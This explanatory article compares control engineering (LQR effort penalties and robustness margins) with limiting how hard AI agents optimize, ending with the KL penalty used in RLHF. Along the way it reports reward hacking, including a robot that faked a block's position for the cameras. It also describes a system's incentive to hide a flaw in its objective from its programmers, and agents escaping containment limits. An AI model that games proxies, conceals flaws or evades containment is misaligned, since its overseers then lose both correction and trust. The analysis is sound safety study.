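# What control engineering teaches about limiting how hard AI agents push

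## Controllers, AI agents and the problem of pushing too hard

Control engineering studies how to keep a machine or process in a desired condition by measuring and correcting it, as thermostats, cruise control and autopilots do. A controller that corrects too weakly doesn't do its job, but correcting too strongly wastes energy, wears out equipment and can make the system swing back and forth instead of settling. Engineers have therefore long had to decide how hard a controller should push. People who build AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal) now face a similar problem. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal with moderate effort may do quite well, while a stronger agent with the same goal does damage. Researchers disagree about how much of the engineers' experience applies to AI agents.

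### A heated room

In a room with an electric heater and a thermostat, the room is the *plant*, the engineers' word for whatever system they want to control. A thermometer is the *sensor*. The heater is the *actuator*, the device that acts on the plant, and the thermostat's circuit is the *controller*, which turns the thermometer's reading into a command for the heater. The course notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* call the rule that links reading to command the *control law*. The temperature on the dial is the *set point*, and the gap between the set point and the reading is the *error*. These parts form a *feedback loop*, in which the heater warms the room, the warmer room changes the reading, and the new reading changes the command.

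The simplest control law makes the heater's power proportional to the error. Suppose the dial is at 20°C, it is 5°C outside, and the room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the street. Let the controller supply 400 watts per degree of error. The temperature T settles where the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

400 × (20 − T) = 100 × (T − 5), which gives T = 17.

The room stays three degrees too cold because the heater would get no power if there were no error. Raising the gain, the number of watts per degree of error, from 400 to 1,400 brings the room to 19°C, still one degree too cold. Nineteenth-century engineers had the same problem with steam engines. *Advanced Simplicity* (Recht, 2026), notes for a graduate seminar on feedback, recounts how James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1868 that holding the set point exactly requires integral control, in which the controller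 adds up the error over time and acts on the total. In the room, the power would keep rising until the error was gone.

Setting the gain very high makes the room's temperature swing, because a real heater takes time to warm and cool, and the thermometer lags behind the air. The heater is still giving out heat when the room passes 20°C, so the room overshoots and the controller cuts the power late. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online companion to a control textbook, lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback, along with the sensor noise that the loop carries into the plant. Both get worse as the controller pushes harder.

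### The same loop with a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to increase a numerical score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on the subject, gives the engineering equivalents of its terms in a footnote: the agent is the controller, the environment is the plant, and an action is a control signal. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's state, picks an action, and receives a number called the *reward*. It picks according to its *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible action (for a chatbot, each possible response). Training adjusts these probabilities to increase the total reward over the long run.

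*Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) divides control problems into tracking, where the controller follows a known reference such as a set point, and optimal control, where it makes some total as large or as small as possible and may have no reference at all. This is a large difference between the thermostat, which tracks, and reinforcement learning, which optimizes. Sutton and colleagues had good reason to want methods that optimize, because nobody can write down in advance the path that each limb of a walking robot should follow, but a designer can specify that the robot should move forward, keep its balance and not damage itself. However, a heater pushes less as the error shrinks, while a system that maximizes a reward has no point at which it stops pushing unless the designer builds one in.

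The designer also has to choose the reward. The designer wants the agent to maximize the *true reward*, but this is often impossible to compute, so training uses a measurable substitute, the *proxy reward*. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that a chess agent rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

As an invented example, suppose the agent gets one point for each piece it captures. At first the proxy works, because players who capture more tend to win more. Average captures rise from five to eight, and the share of games won rises from 30 to 55 percent. Then average captures climb to eleven while wins fall to 40 percent, because the agent takes pieces that its opponent offers as bait. Taking the bait is *reward hacking*, which means gaining proxy reward in ways that fail the intended task. The stretch of training after average captures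 pass eight, where the proxy still rises and the true reward falls, is *over-optimization*.

Making an agent more skilled doesn't solve this problem. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that learns to play video games from its score. If it finds a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game, and a better learner finds more glitches.

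In the chess example the agent did well near its starting point and badly far from it, so it would help to measure how far training has moved a policy. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). Write π₀(a) for the probability that the policy before training gives to action a, and π(a) for the probability afterwards. The divergence is the sum, over all actions, of

π(a) × ln[π(a) / π₀(a)].

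Suppose that in some position the chess agent can capture or defend, and before training it does each half the time. After training it captures with probability 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to 0.531 bits. If the original policy had captured only 1% of the time, the divergence would be 3.82 nats, about ten times as much. The measure therefore depends heavily on how unusual the new behavior was for the old policy, but not on whether the behavior is good. It also depends on the order of the policies, and swapping them in the first calculation gives 0.511 nats.

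### One pink car

Writers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, described the problem of pushing too hard years before agents were strong enough to show much of it. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagined an artificial general intelligence (a system with broad, human-like abilities) doing limited jobs for its users. If told to paint one car pink, it should do that and stop, rather than go on to fill the galaxies with pink cars. Yudkowsky called this restraint *mild optimization*.

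A modest goal is not enough to keep an agent from pushing too hard, as Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Mild optimization* explains. Suppose an agent scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car earns nothing. The agent can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, and it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with 0.999. If each attempt to paint a car fails one time in a thousand, independently of the others, painting a second car cuts the chance of total failure to one in a million, and a third cuts it to one in a billion. A thermostat doesn't make extra attempts like these, because its error is zero when the reading matches the dial, and its circuit doesn't account for the chance that the thermometer is wrong.

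Penalizing side effects does not solve the problem either. According to Arbital, an agent under such a penalty could work hard to reduce its side effects in the twentieth decimal place, and in doing so it would find any flaw in how the designers had defined a side effect. Yudkowsky mentions that an agent might tamper with people's brains so that nobody noticed their cars had changed color. A solution to mild optimization therefore has to keep the agent from hunting for every loophole in its instructions and from treating it as acceptable to build a second agent that pushes harder to get the job done.

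In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that learning could handle most of the unwanted behavior without a separate solution, because people would reject plans with huge side effects and the agent would learn from the rejections. This approach depends on the quality of the human judgments. Taylor and colleagues treated mild optimization as a separate problem, but noted that it was unclear how to measure optimization and therefore how to penalize too much of it. They pointed out that many AI systems had been mild only because they were weak, and that game designers deliberately get a similar effect when they limit how far ahead a computer opponent can search.

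By late 2026, the limited ability of AI agents offers much less protection, because they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In several incidents that year, agents got past limits their developers had intended to contain them.

### Whether control theory should guide alignment

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal optimal control should be central to alignment research. In Perrier's view, much of the existing work consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to compare or extend to the next model. Control theory would supply a common mathematics of states, actions, costs and uncertainty. Perrier also proposes a ten-layer stack, from physical hardware to social governance, so that researchers can say where each safeguard acts and whether it interferes with another.

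A toy example in Perrier's paper treats a model's internal parameters as the state of the plant and each training update as a control action. The penalty grows as the parameters move away from a target and as the updates get larger. A noisy safety score, which depends linearly on the parameters, serves as the sensor. Standard methods then give the best controller. But the example assumes that the target and the link between parameters and safety are known, and nobody knows either for a large language model.

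Perrier acknowledges the objection that a precise objective invites reward hacking, but argues that this is true of every approach based on optimization and that control theory at least has tools for worst cases and adversaries. This answer is fair but incomplete, because those tools protect only against errors within a range the designer has described, and the loopholes that cause trouble tend to be ones nobody thought to describe.

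A simpler argument for control theory relies on feedback and hardly at all on optimal control. Spacecraft reach Mars by measuring how far they have strayed and firing thrusters to correct it, not by launching at a perfectly calculated angle. An AI system that keeps learning after its release will stray too, so its developers should test it often and retrain it when the tests show drift, instead of relying entirely on getting its values exactly right at the start. Simple controllers often manage systems far more complicated than themselves, which supports this argument. But it holds only if AI developers, like spacecraft engineers, have a sensor that detects the drift and a correction that reliably acts in the right direction.

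Ben Recht, who teaches feedback and learning at Berkeley, takes the opposing view. In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht (2026) doubts that optimal control gives real robustness. Designers can't solve most optimal control problems exactly, outside a few simple cases, so they can't be sure that the program is solving the original problem. The best-known simple case once seemed to tolerate large errors in the designer's model, but John Doyle showed that this tolerance can vanish when the controller has to estimate the plant's state from noisy measurements. Recht thinks robustness ultimately comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programs.

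Recht notes in *Reticulating Splines* (2026) that a controller trained in a simulator often fits quirks of the simulator that do not exist in the real world. This is very similar to a game-playing program exploiting a glitch. In *Maximum Principles* (2026), Recht likens optimal control design to what reinforcement learning researchers call reward shaping, because the engineer looks for a solvable problem that is close enough to the real one. If that is right, control engineers have always worked with proxies, and their tools do not solve the proxy problem.

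None of this is an argument against feedback, and Recht stresses how well simple controllers work on uncertain machinery. The disagreement with Perrier is about optimal control and its guarantees. Someone could agree with Recht on this and still accept the argument from spacecraft.

### How an agent differs from a heater

Three differences limit what an engineer's experience can teach about agents.

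An engineer knows the limits of an actuator. A two-kilowatt heater delivers at most two kilowatts, whatever signal the controller sends. But no one can list in advance everything an agent with access to a computer might do, because it can write new programs and may reach other machines. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the calculation of reward outside the agent because the agent must not be able to change it at will. That convention is reasonable for a robot arm, but developers have to enforce it when an agent runs on the same network as the program that scores it.

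A controller such as a thermostat also has no model of the person who designed or set it, so it cannot try to influence that person or resist recalibration. A capable agent might model its designers and try to influence them. Taylor and colleagues observe that if a system can represent its programmers' beliefs and wishes, and its objective has a flaw, it has an incentive to hide the flaw, because fixing it would replace the objective the system now pursues.

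Finally, the set point is usually something an engineer can measure. If a thermometer is a degree out, a second thermometer will reveal the error. No similar instrument can measure what a user wanted. Christiano, in another comment on Yudkowsky's page, passed on a case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn, in which a robot that was meant to put a block in a slot instead held the block so that it looked to the cameras as if it were in place. As Christiano remembered it, the researchers fixed this by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints. They could do so because a better sensor can detect where a block is, but it is much harder to measure whether an essay is honest or a plan is wise.

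People who worry about agents that push too hard propose four main remedies. Some would penalize effort, as when a designer subtracts a little reward for every jerky movement of a robot arm. Others would have the agent aim for a range of acceptable results and stop once it is inside. A third group would set hard limits on what the agent can do, however much it could gain by doing more. A fourth would fix the signal first, because an agent with the wrong target will get the wrong result even if it pushes gently. They disagree about what to penalize, how heavily to penalize it, and what an agent does when a limit stops it short of its goal.

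## The case for charging for effort: the linear-quadratic regulator

Engineers who want a controller to push less usually put a price on its actions. Their standard method is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR. "Linear" describes the plant, whose rate of change is a weighted sum of its present condition and the controller's action. "Quadratic" describes the cost, which adds up squares. For a plant with a single error x and a single action u, the controller minimizes

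J = ∫ (q x² + r u²) dt

from the present into the indefinite future. The integral of u² is the *control effort*. The error weight q and the *effort weight* r set how much a unit of each costs. Squaring treats a push to the left like a push to the right, and it makes one large push cost more than two pushes half the size. In larger plants x and u are lists of numbers, and the weights become matrices, Q and R.

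*Optimal Linear State Feedback Control Systems*, a chapter from a control textbook, explains that minimizing squared error alone, with no effort term, generally leads to inputs that grow without limit. A harder push always removes the error a little sooner, so there is always a better controller. With an effort term, there is a point past which pushing harder adds more to the effort term than it takes off the error term.

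### From saturation to Apollo

Newton, Gould and Kaiser (1957) gave an early standard account of this approach in *Analytical design of linear feedback controls*. They penalized effort to avoid *saturation*, in which an actuator has reached its limit and cannot deliver more, whatever the controller commands. *Modern Wiener-Hopf Design of Optimal Controllers* (Youla, Bongiorno and Jabr, 1976) describes the squared-effort term as a penalty that kept the plant away from saturation, with a weight that traded this protection against accuracy. The penalty therefore began as a substitute for a limit on effort. Newton's method could produce a controller that cancelled a plant's instability on paper but left the real loop unstable, so Newton restricted it to plants that settle down by themselves.

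Rudolf Kalman removed that restriction in 1960. *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017) reports that Kalman dated the problem to Norbert Wiener and Hall in about 1943, so the cost function was not new. The earlier solutions analyzed signals by frequency and did not lead easily to efficient algorithms, especially for plants with several inputs. Kalman instead described the plant by its *state*, the numbers, such as positions and velocities, that determine its future once the future inputs are known. The best controller then followed from a single equation that a digital computer could solve. Engineers on the Apollo lunar program adopted the theory almost at once.

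### One variable, solved in full

With one variable the solution takes a few lines. Let the plant be

dx/dt = a x + u.

If a is negative, the error dies away by itself, as a hot drink cools to room temperature. If a is positive, the plant is unstable and the error grows by itself, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a palm.

Write p x² for the lowest total cost the controller can achieve from error x onwards. It has to be proportional to x², because doubling the error and every later action multiplies each term of the cost by four. Over a short time dt the controller incurs a cost of (q x² + r u²) dt, while the cost still to come changes by 2px(ax + u) dt. With the best action the two add up to zero, and with any other action the sum is positive. The best u therefore minimizes

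q x² + r u² + 2px(ax + u).

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −(p/r) x. The best controller is thus proportional, like the one in the heated room, with gain k = p/r. Putting this u back into the expression and setting it to zero gives q + 2ap − p²/r = 0, the one-variable form of what engineers call the Riccati equation. After division by r it becomes k² − 2ak − q/r = 0, and the positive root is

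k = a + √(a² + q/r).

Only the ratio of the weights matters. Multiplying both by ten leaves the controller as it was.

Under this controller the error shrinks at the rate c = √(a² + q/r). From a starting error of 1, the squared error adds up to 1/(2c) over all time and the squared effort to k²/(2c). With q = 1, three effort weights give these results for an unstable plant (a = 1) and a stable one (a = −1):

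| Effort weight r | Gain k, unstable plant | Total squared effort, unstable plant | Gain k, stable plant | Total squared effort, stable plant | Total squared error, either plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 11.05 | 6.07 | 9.05 | 4.07 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 2.06 | 0.41 | 0.061 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 2.005 | 2.00 | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.498 |

On the stable plant, penalizing effort works as hoped. Raising the penalty r from 1 to 100 cuts the effort by a factor of about 5,000. As r grows further, the gain falls to zero, so the controller stops acting and the error fades on its own.

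The same increase in r on the unstable plant reduces effort by only 3 percent but still raises the total squared error by 41 percent. However large r becomes, k never falls below 2a. Bernhardsson and Åström work through this limiting case in *Control System Design*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University. They conclude that the way to stabilize an unstable plant with the least effort is to mirror it, which means that a plant that ran away at rate a now settles at that same rate.

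The floor is 2a, even though any gain above a stops the error from growing, because a controller with a gain just above a has to push for so long that it uses more effort in total. With a = 1, a gain of 1.1 uses 6.05 units of effort, a gain of 2 uses 2 units, and a gain of 3 uses 2.25.

The floor also depends on counting costs forever. If the controller does nothing on an unstable plant, the squared error grows without limit, so doing nothing is never the better choice, however large r is. Kalman's formulation also covered problems that run for a fixed period, where doing nothing can be better. Suppose the designer counts costs for just one unit of time, with a = 1, q = 1 and a starting error of 1. Doing nothing gives a total cost of 3.19. A gain of 2 gives 0.43 for the error plus 1.73r for the effort. Once r passes about 1.6, doing nothing has a lower total cost than stabilizing the plant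 with that gain, but it leaves a larger error for whatever controls the plant next.

A penalty on an AI agent's effort should produce both kinds of behavior. If the task stays on track without the agent's help, a heavy penalty will make the agent nearly idle. If the agent's score collapses unless it keeps acting, the penalty will remove only the effort beyond what is needed to prevent the collapse. The agent will keep making that remaining effort even if the score measures the wrong thing.

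### What the controller tolerates

So far the designer's model has been exactly right, which never happens. Motors wear, and an aircraft's rudder has more effect at high speed than at low speed. Suppose the plant receives m times the action the controller computed. The error then obeys

dx/dt = (a − mk) x,

and the loop is stable as long as m is greater than a/k. Since k is always more than 2a on an unstable plant, a/k is always less than one half. The actuator can lose half its strength and the loop will still settle. In the other direction there is no limit, because a larger m only makes the error shrink faster. The range of factors by which the gain can be wrong before the loop becomes unstable is the *gain margin*, and for the LQR it runs from one half to infinity. The gain can even keep changing within that range during operation, as Bernhardsson and Åström point out.

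A second guarantee covers timing. If an actuator responds late to a steady oscillation, engineers express the lateness as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. The LQR tolerates errors of up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. The argument uses complex numbers, which can record a change of size and a shift of timing together. When an oscillation of frequency ω goes once around the loop, the loop multiplies it by L = k/(iω − a), and the loop is on the brink of instability if L = −1 at some frequency. The distance from L to −1 is

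|1 + L| = √((ω² + c²)/(ω² + a²)).

Because c² = a² + q/r, this distance is never less than 1. At a frequency where the oscillation comes back at its original size, L lies on the circle of radius 1 around zero, at least 1 away from −1. Two points on that circle that are exactly 1 apart form an equilateral triangle with the center, so L and −1 are at least 60 degrees apart. A timing shift of less than 60 degrees therefore cannot move L to −1.

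Sixty degrees is a sixth of a cycle, however, so it allows less delay in a faster loop. With a = 1 and q = 1, the loop tolerates a delay of 0.60 time units at r = 100, 0.52 at r = 1 and only 0.13 at r = 0.01. Concern about late responses is therefore a good reason to penalize effort more heavily. On this plant, though, a heavier penalty reduces the gain margin. At r = 0.01 the actuator could lose 90 percent of its strength before the loop failed, but at r = 100 it could lose only 50 percent. An unstable plant needs a minimum gain to keep it stable, and penalizing effort more heavily brings the controller's gain closer to that minimum.

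A designer can get some of that reserve back by turning up the gain after solving the problem. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a lecture for a control course, does this for a device that holds an object up with a magnet. The lecturer computes the gains for an unlimited effort penalty, then multiplies them by three. The resulting loop tolerates a timing error of just over 80 degrees. A simpler controller, which reacts to the error and its rate of change, tolerates less than 30 degrees with a comparable peak action. A third design, in which the engineer directly chooses how fast the loop should settle, tolerates about 70 degrees. In this example, the effort penalty helped find a good direction for the push, and the engineer set its strength separately.

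Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws with a Specified Gain and Phase*, trace these guarantees to the inequality above, |1 + L| ≥ 1, which Kalman proved. Poh Kam Wong and Athans (1975) credit Anderson and Moore with the margins for plants with one input. Margins are harder to guarantee for plants with several inputs, because all the actuators may be wrong at once.

By then the question had become urgent. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall a classified study of a Trident submarine controller that combined an LQR with a program that estimated the state from noisy measurements. In simulations of moderately rough seas, the submarine surfaced unexpectedly. A similar design for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also disappointed its engineers. In 1975 Wong proved that the LQR keeps its gain margin, from one half to infinity,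 in every input at the same time. Safonov and Michael Athans proved the same for the 60-degree margin in work published in 1976 and 1977.

### Beyond linear plants

Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, extended both margins to plants that are not linear. The one-variable case contains the main idea. Let V = p x² be the lowest future cost under the original design, and let u be the action the controller computes. If the plant receives m times that action, V changes at the rate

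−q x² − (2m − 1) r u².

When m is at least one half, neither term can be positive, so V keeps falling until the error is gone. The 2 in this expression comes from the square on u. The theorem does not require the plant's own motion to be linear, as long as the action enters linearly, the charge on it is quadratic and the optimal cost is a smooth function of the state. It also covers plants with random disturbances. If the disturbances never die away, stability means only that the state does not run off to infinity.

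Tsitsiklis and Athans show that a steeper charge, such as the fourth power of the action, weakens the guarantee, though an engineer might prefer it because it is very mild for small pushes and severe for large ones. For a charge on u raised to the power 2n, their condition requires the gain to stay above 1 − 1/(2n) of its design value, which is 50 percent for the square, 75 percent for the fourth power and 90 percent for the tenth. A very high power is close to a hard limit, since the charge is almost zero below a certain action and vast above it. The guaranteed tolerance for a weak actuator therefore shrinks towards zero as the power rises.

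### The conditions

All of these results assume that the controller can measure the whole state exactly. In MIT's magnet experiment it can measure only two of the three state variables, and in the course's propeller experiment only one. It has to estimate the rest, and Doyle showed that the guarantee can vanish when the controller relies on estimates.

The margins also depend on the model having the right structure. They cover an actuator that is stronger or weaker than the designer thought, but an overlooked part of the plant can undo them. If the unstable plant with a = 1 also has a delay of 0.1 time units, the total gain must stay below about 15.1, so the upper margin is no longer infinite. At r = 0.01, where k = 11.05, a 36 percent increase in gain destabilizes the loop. At r = 1 the gain would have to rise more than sixfold, and at r = 100 more than sevenfold. Here the effort charge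 protects against a mistake the designer never modeled, which is perhaps the best practical argument for it. The protection comes from the low gain, though, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular amount of it.

A further condition is easy to break by accident. The cost must contain no *cross-terms*, products of the error and the action. Bernhardsson and Åström warn that such terms appear when a designer adds a penalty on how the state moves, a common tuning trick. Suppose a designer wants a smooth ride on the plant dx/dt = x + u and chooses the cost

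0.1 x² + 0.1 u² + 0.9 (dx/dt)².

Replacing dx/dt with x + u turns the cost into x² + u² + 1.8 x u. For a cross-term 2n x u, the best gain is a + √(a² + (q − 2an)/r), which is below 2a whenever 2an is greater than q. Here k is 1.45, and the loop fails if the actuator loses 31 percent of its strength. Without the smoothness penalty, k would be 2.41 and the actuator could lose 58 percent. A reasonable request for gentler motion has removed the guarantee, even though the gain is still optimal for the new cost. With several inputs, the effort matrix R must also penalize each input separately for the margins to hold in each one.

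The theorems require a known plant, an action that affects it linearly and a state that the controller can measure exactly. None of these conditions hold when a language model works on a user's computer, so an AI developer can't rely on the theorems. The basic trade-off still applies, though, because penalizing action reduces it but increases error.

### A charge is not a cap

The best action is −kx, so doubling the error doubles the action. With a = 1 and q = r = 1, an error of 1 produces an action of size 2.41, and an error of 100 produces an action of size 241. The penalty on the larger action is 10,000 times as high, but the penalty on the larger error has grown by the same factor, so the larger action is still optimal.

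The same arithmetic applies to any agent that receives a reward of g for each unit of an action u, minus a penalty of r u². Its best action is g/(2r). If a flaw in the proxy reward makes g a thousand times larger than the designer expected, the agent takes a thousand times as much of the action. The penalty therefore restrains every ordinary action but does not stop the agent from exploiting the flaw.

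Real actuators have limits, and a quadratic penalty on effort does not keep the controller within them. *Dynamic Gain Adaptation in Linear Quadratic Regulators* (Komaee) notes that any fixed gain will demand too much of the actuator if the starting error is large enough. Designers usually choose the largest gain that stays within the limit in the worst case they expect. Worst cases are rare, so most of the time the controller uses only part of the available strength. Komaee proposes a penalty that rises with distance from the target. The controller then uses a lower gain when the error is large, where it might otherwise saturate the actuator, and a higher gain when the error is small. *Model predictive control* instead includes the limits in an optimization problem and solves a new one at each step. It handles true limits properly but requires far more computing power.

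*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator, Linear and Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives a recent example, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. Its effort charge looks heavy. After scaling each quantity by a typical size, the designers gave the motor voltage a weight of 250, against 50 for the largest of the four error weights. They still had to add a separate rule clipping the voltage at 2.2 volts in either direction. With their gains, a tilt of about 14 degrees calls for the full 2.2 volts even if the robot is at rest and in position. With the clip in place, the controller guarantees stability only for starting states close enough to upright. No choice of weights could remove this kind of restriction entirely. On the plant dx/dt = x + u, for example, if the action cannot exceed 1, an error greater than 1 will grow whatever the controller does.

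A charge on effort can enforce a cap on total squared effort, but a given charge meets the cap for only one size of starting error. *Optimal Linear State Feedback Control Systems* describes how a designer can find the right r by solving the problem for many values of r, plotting total error against total effort, and picking the point on the curve where the effort equals the cap. The effort weight then acts as a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight chosen so that the optimizer's solution satisfies a constraint. With the same weight, a different starting error uses a different amount of effort. On the unstable plant with r = 1, a starting error of 1 uses 2.06 units, and a starting error of 10 uses 206. Some caps are also impossible to meet, since no value of r brings the effort on that plant below 2 units for a starting error of 1. This kind of cap also limits only the total effort over time, not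 the size of any single push.

The word "optimal" also deserves some suspicion, because a gain is optimal only for a particular choice of weights. The gains 11.05, 2.41 and 2.005 are all optimal for the same plant under different weights, and on an unstable plant every gain above 2a is optimal for some choice. Solving the equation for the ratio gives q/r = k(k − 2a), so an engineer who wants a gain of 5 on the plant with a = 1 can set q/r to 15 and call the result optimal. Only gains at or below 2a are ruled out. Which of the remaining gains is optimal depends on the weights, and even for the simple problem of holding a motor at a constant speed, *Optimal Linear State Feedback Control Systems* leaves the designer to find the weights by trial and error.

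## The same charge in AI training: the KL penalty

Developers of language models also penalize effort, though they rarely call it that. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's responses, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the first model to get high scores from the second. The score is a proxy reward, and it is most reliable for responses like the ones people compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves away from the *reference policy*, which is usually the model as it was before this training began.

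Write g(y) for the proxy reward of a response y, π₀(y) for its probability under the reference policy, and π(y) for its probability now. Training maximizes the average of

g(y) − β ln[π(y) / π₀(y)].

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, so the model loses β points of reward for each nat of divergence. This deduction is the *KL penalty*. A response that has become ten times as common loses 2.3β points, and one that has become ten times as rare gains 2.3β.

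### From noisy machines to language models

The penalty comes from work on controlling noisy machines. Random disturbances make most nonlinear control problems too large to solve exactly. Kappen's 2005 paper *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* described a class of problems that stays manageable. The plant's own motion can take any form, but the action must enter linearly and the effort term must be quadratic, as in the LQR. The effort weight must also be inversely proportional to the strength of the noise. A computer can then find the best action by simulating many random runs of the plant with no control. It averages the random pushes at the start of each run, giving more weight to runs that turned out well.

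Under this condition on the noise, the penalty on control is small in directions where the plant is noisy and large where it is steady. Kappen points out in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* that the theory allows no control when there is no noise.

In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Emanuel Todorov considers a plant that jumps at random between a finite number of states, and lets the controller change the probability of each jump directly. The penalty for doing so is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. Todorov explains this penalty as a payment. Before each jump, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, then pays the price of whichever state comes up. The KL divergence is the expected payment.

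Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, cite both lines of work and prove that Todorov's charge includes Kappen's squared effort as a special case. Suppose that without control the action is random, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of mean zero and covariance S. The controller shifts the mean to u and leaves the spread alone. For an outcome x, the logarithm of the new probability density divided by the old one is

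uᵀS⁻¹x − ½ uᵀS⁻¹u.

After the shift, x is equal to u on average. The average of the whole expression, which is the KL divergence, is therefore

½ uᵀS⁻¹u.

For a single action with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is u²/(2σ²). A KL penalty with coefficient β therefore penalizes squared effort, with an effort weight of β/(2σ²). A push of size 2 gives a divergence of 2 nats if σ is 1, and 200 nats if σ is 0.1.

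The same formula holds in continuous time, with σ² as the noise variance per unit of time. For the unstable plant in the previous section, with β = 1, a noise variance of 50 gives an effort weight of 0.01 and a gain of 11.05. A variance of 0.005 gives an effort weight of 100 and a gain of 2.005. An engineer designing an LQR chooses these weights to reflect fuel, wear or actuator limits. Under a KL penalty, the noise determines the weights except for their overall level, which the designer sets through β.

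*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to neural networks that generate sequences, such as melodies. It presents its method as KL control and cites Todorov's paper and the journal version of Kappen, Gómez and Opper's. A network already trained on data replaces the uncontrolled plant, and a copy of it learns to earn rewards while staying close to the original.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, then applied the penalty to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with rewards learned from human comparisons. They say they follow Jaques, and they don't cite Kappen or Todorov. The idea of penalizing control effort therefore reached language models through Jaques, and someone who started from Ziegler's paper could easily miss where the penalty came from. Zhao (2026) still makes the connection to control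 in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, which has a section called "RLHF as KL-Regularized Control".

### The best policy under the penalty

The penalized problem has an exact solution. Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) exp(g(y)/β) over all responses, and define a policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(g(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives g(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the training objective cancels π₀ and leaves

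β ln Z − β × (the KL divergence of π from π*).

Training cannot change the first term. The divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives this argument for controllers, and Ziegler and colleagues use the same formula for text. They estimate the best policy's reward by drawing many samples from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(g/β), much as Kappen estimates the best action.

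In words, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that a reward hack has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward of 10, and that every other response has a reward of 1. The hack's lead of 9 points multiplies its odds by exp(9/β):

| β | Factor on the odds, exp(9/β) | Probability of the hack | KL divergence (nats) |
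| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90 | 0.9% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 8,103 | 45% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 65.7 million | 99.98% | 9.2 |

Cutting β to a quarter takes the hack from rare to nearly certain. The penalty can't rise much further after that, because a model that always hacks has moved only ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats, from the reference model. At β = 0.5, the penalty for always hacking is 4.6 points of reward, while the hack gains 9. Todorov proves more generally that the KL divergence at any step can never exceed the negative logarithm of the smallest nonzero reference probability.

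The formula describes the best possible policy, and actual training may stop short of it. In one of Ziegler's experiments, which used a small model and a known reward, the policies trained for two million samples earned well below the best reward possible at their distance from the reference. Further training closed most of the gap. An incompletely trained model may therefore hack less often than the table implies, but this protection shrinks as training continues.

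*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as a Bayesian update, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence. Here the reference policy is the prior, and exp(g/β) is the strength of the evidence that a response is good. The mathematics is the same, but this reading helps check whether β is reasonable. Setting β to 0.5 in the example means treating a lead of 9 points as evidence of 65.7 million to one, and few people would trust a reward model that far.

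### What the penalty protects

The penalty's most visible benefit is fluent text. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model without it to continue stories in a positive tone, as judged by a program trained on product reviews. The model wrote cheerful nonsense with phrases like "easily easily easily!" A bonus for variety did not help, because nonsense can also be varied. When they used the penalty and replaced the program's judgments with people's, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 88 percent of the time.

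Jaques and colleagues saw something similar with melodies. Their original network had learned from 30,000 songs, but 63 percent of the notes it produced belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. When they rewarded it for following rules of music theory and applied the penalty, this share fell almost to zero, and listeners liked the new melodies better. A network that learned from the rules alone drifted so far that the original network assigned its notes about the same probability as random ones. The rules covered only part of what makes music good, and the original network supplied much of the rest.

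The best argument for the penalty is probably that the reference policy contains a great deal that nobody thought to write into the reward. A reward model covers only what people happened to compare. Ziegler and colleagues deliberately asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also wanted to keep the model close to the kind of text the reward model had learned from, where its scores were more likely to be right.

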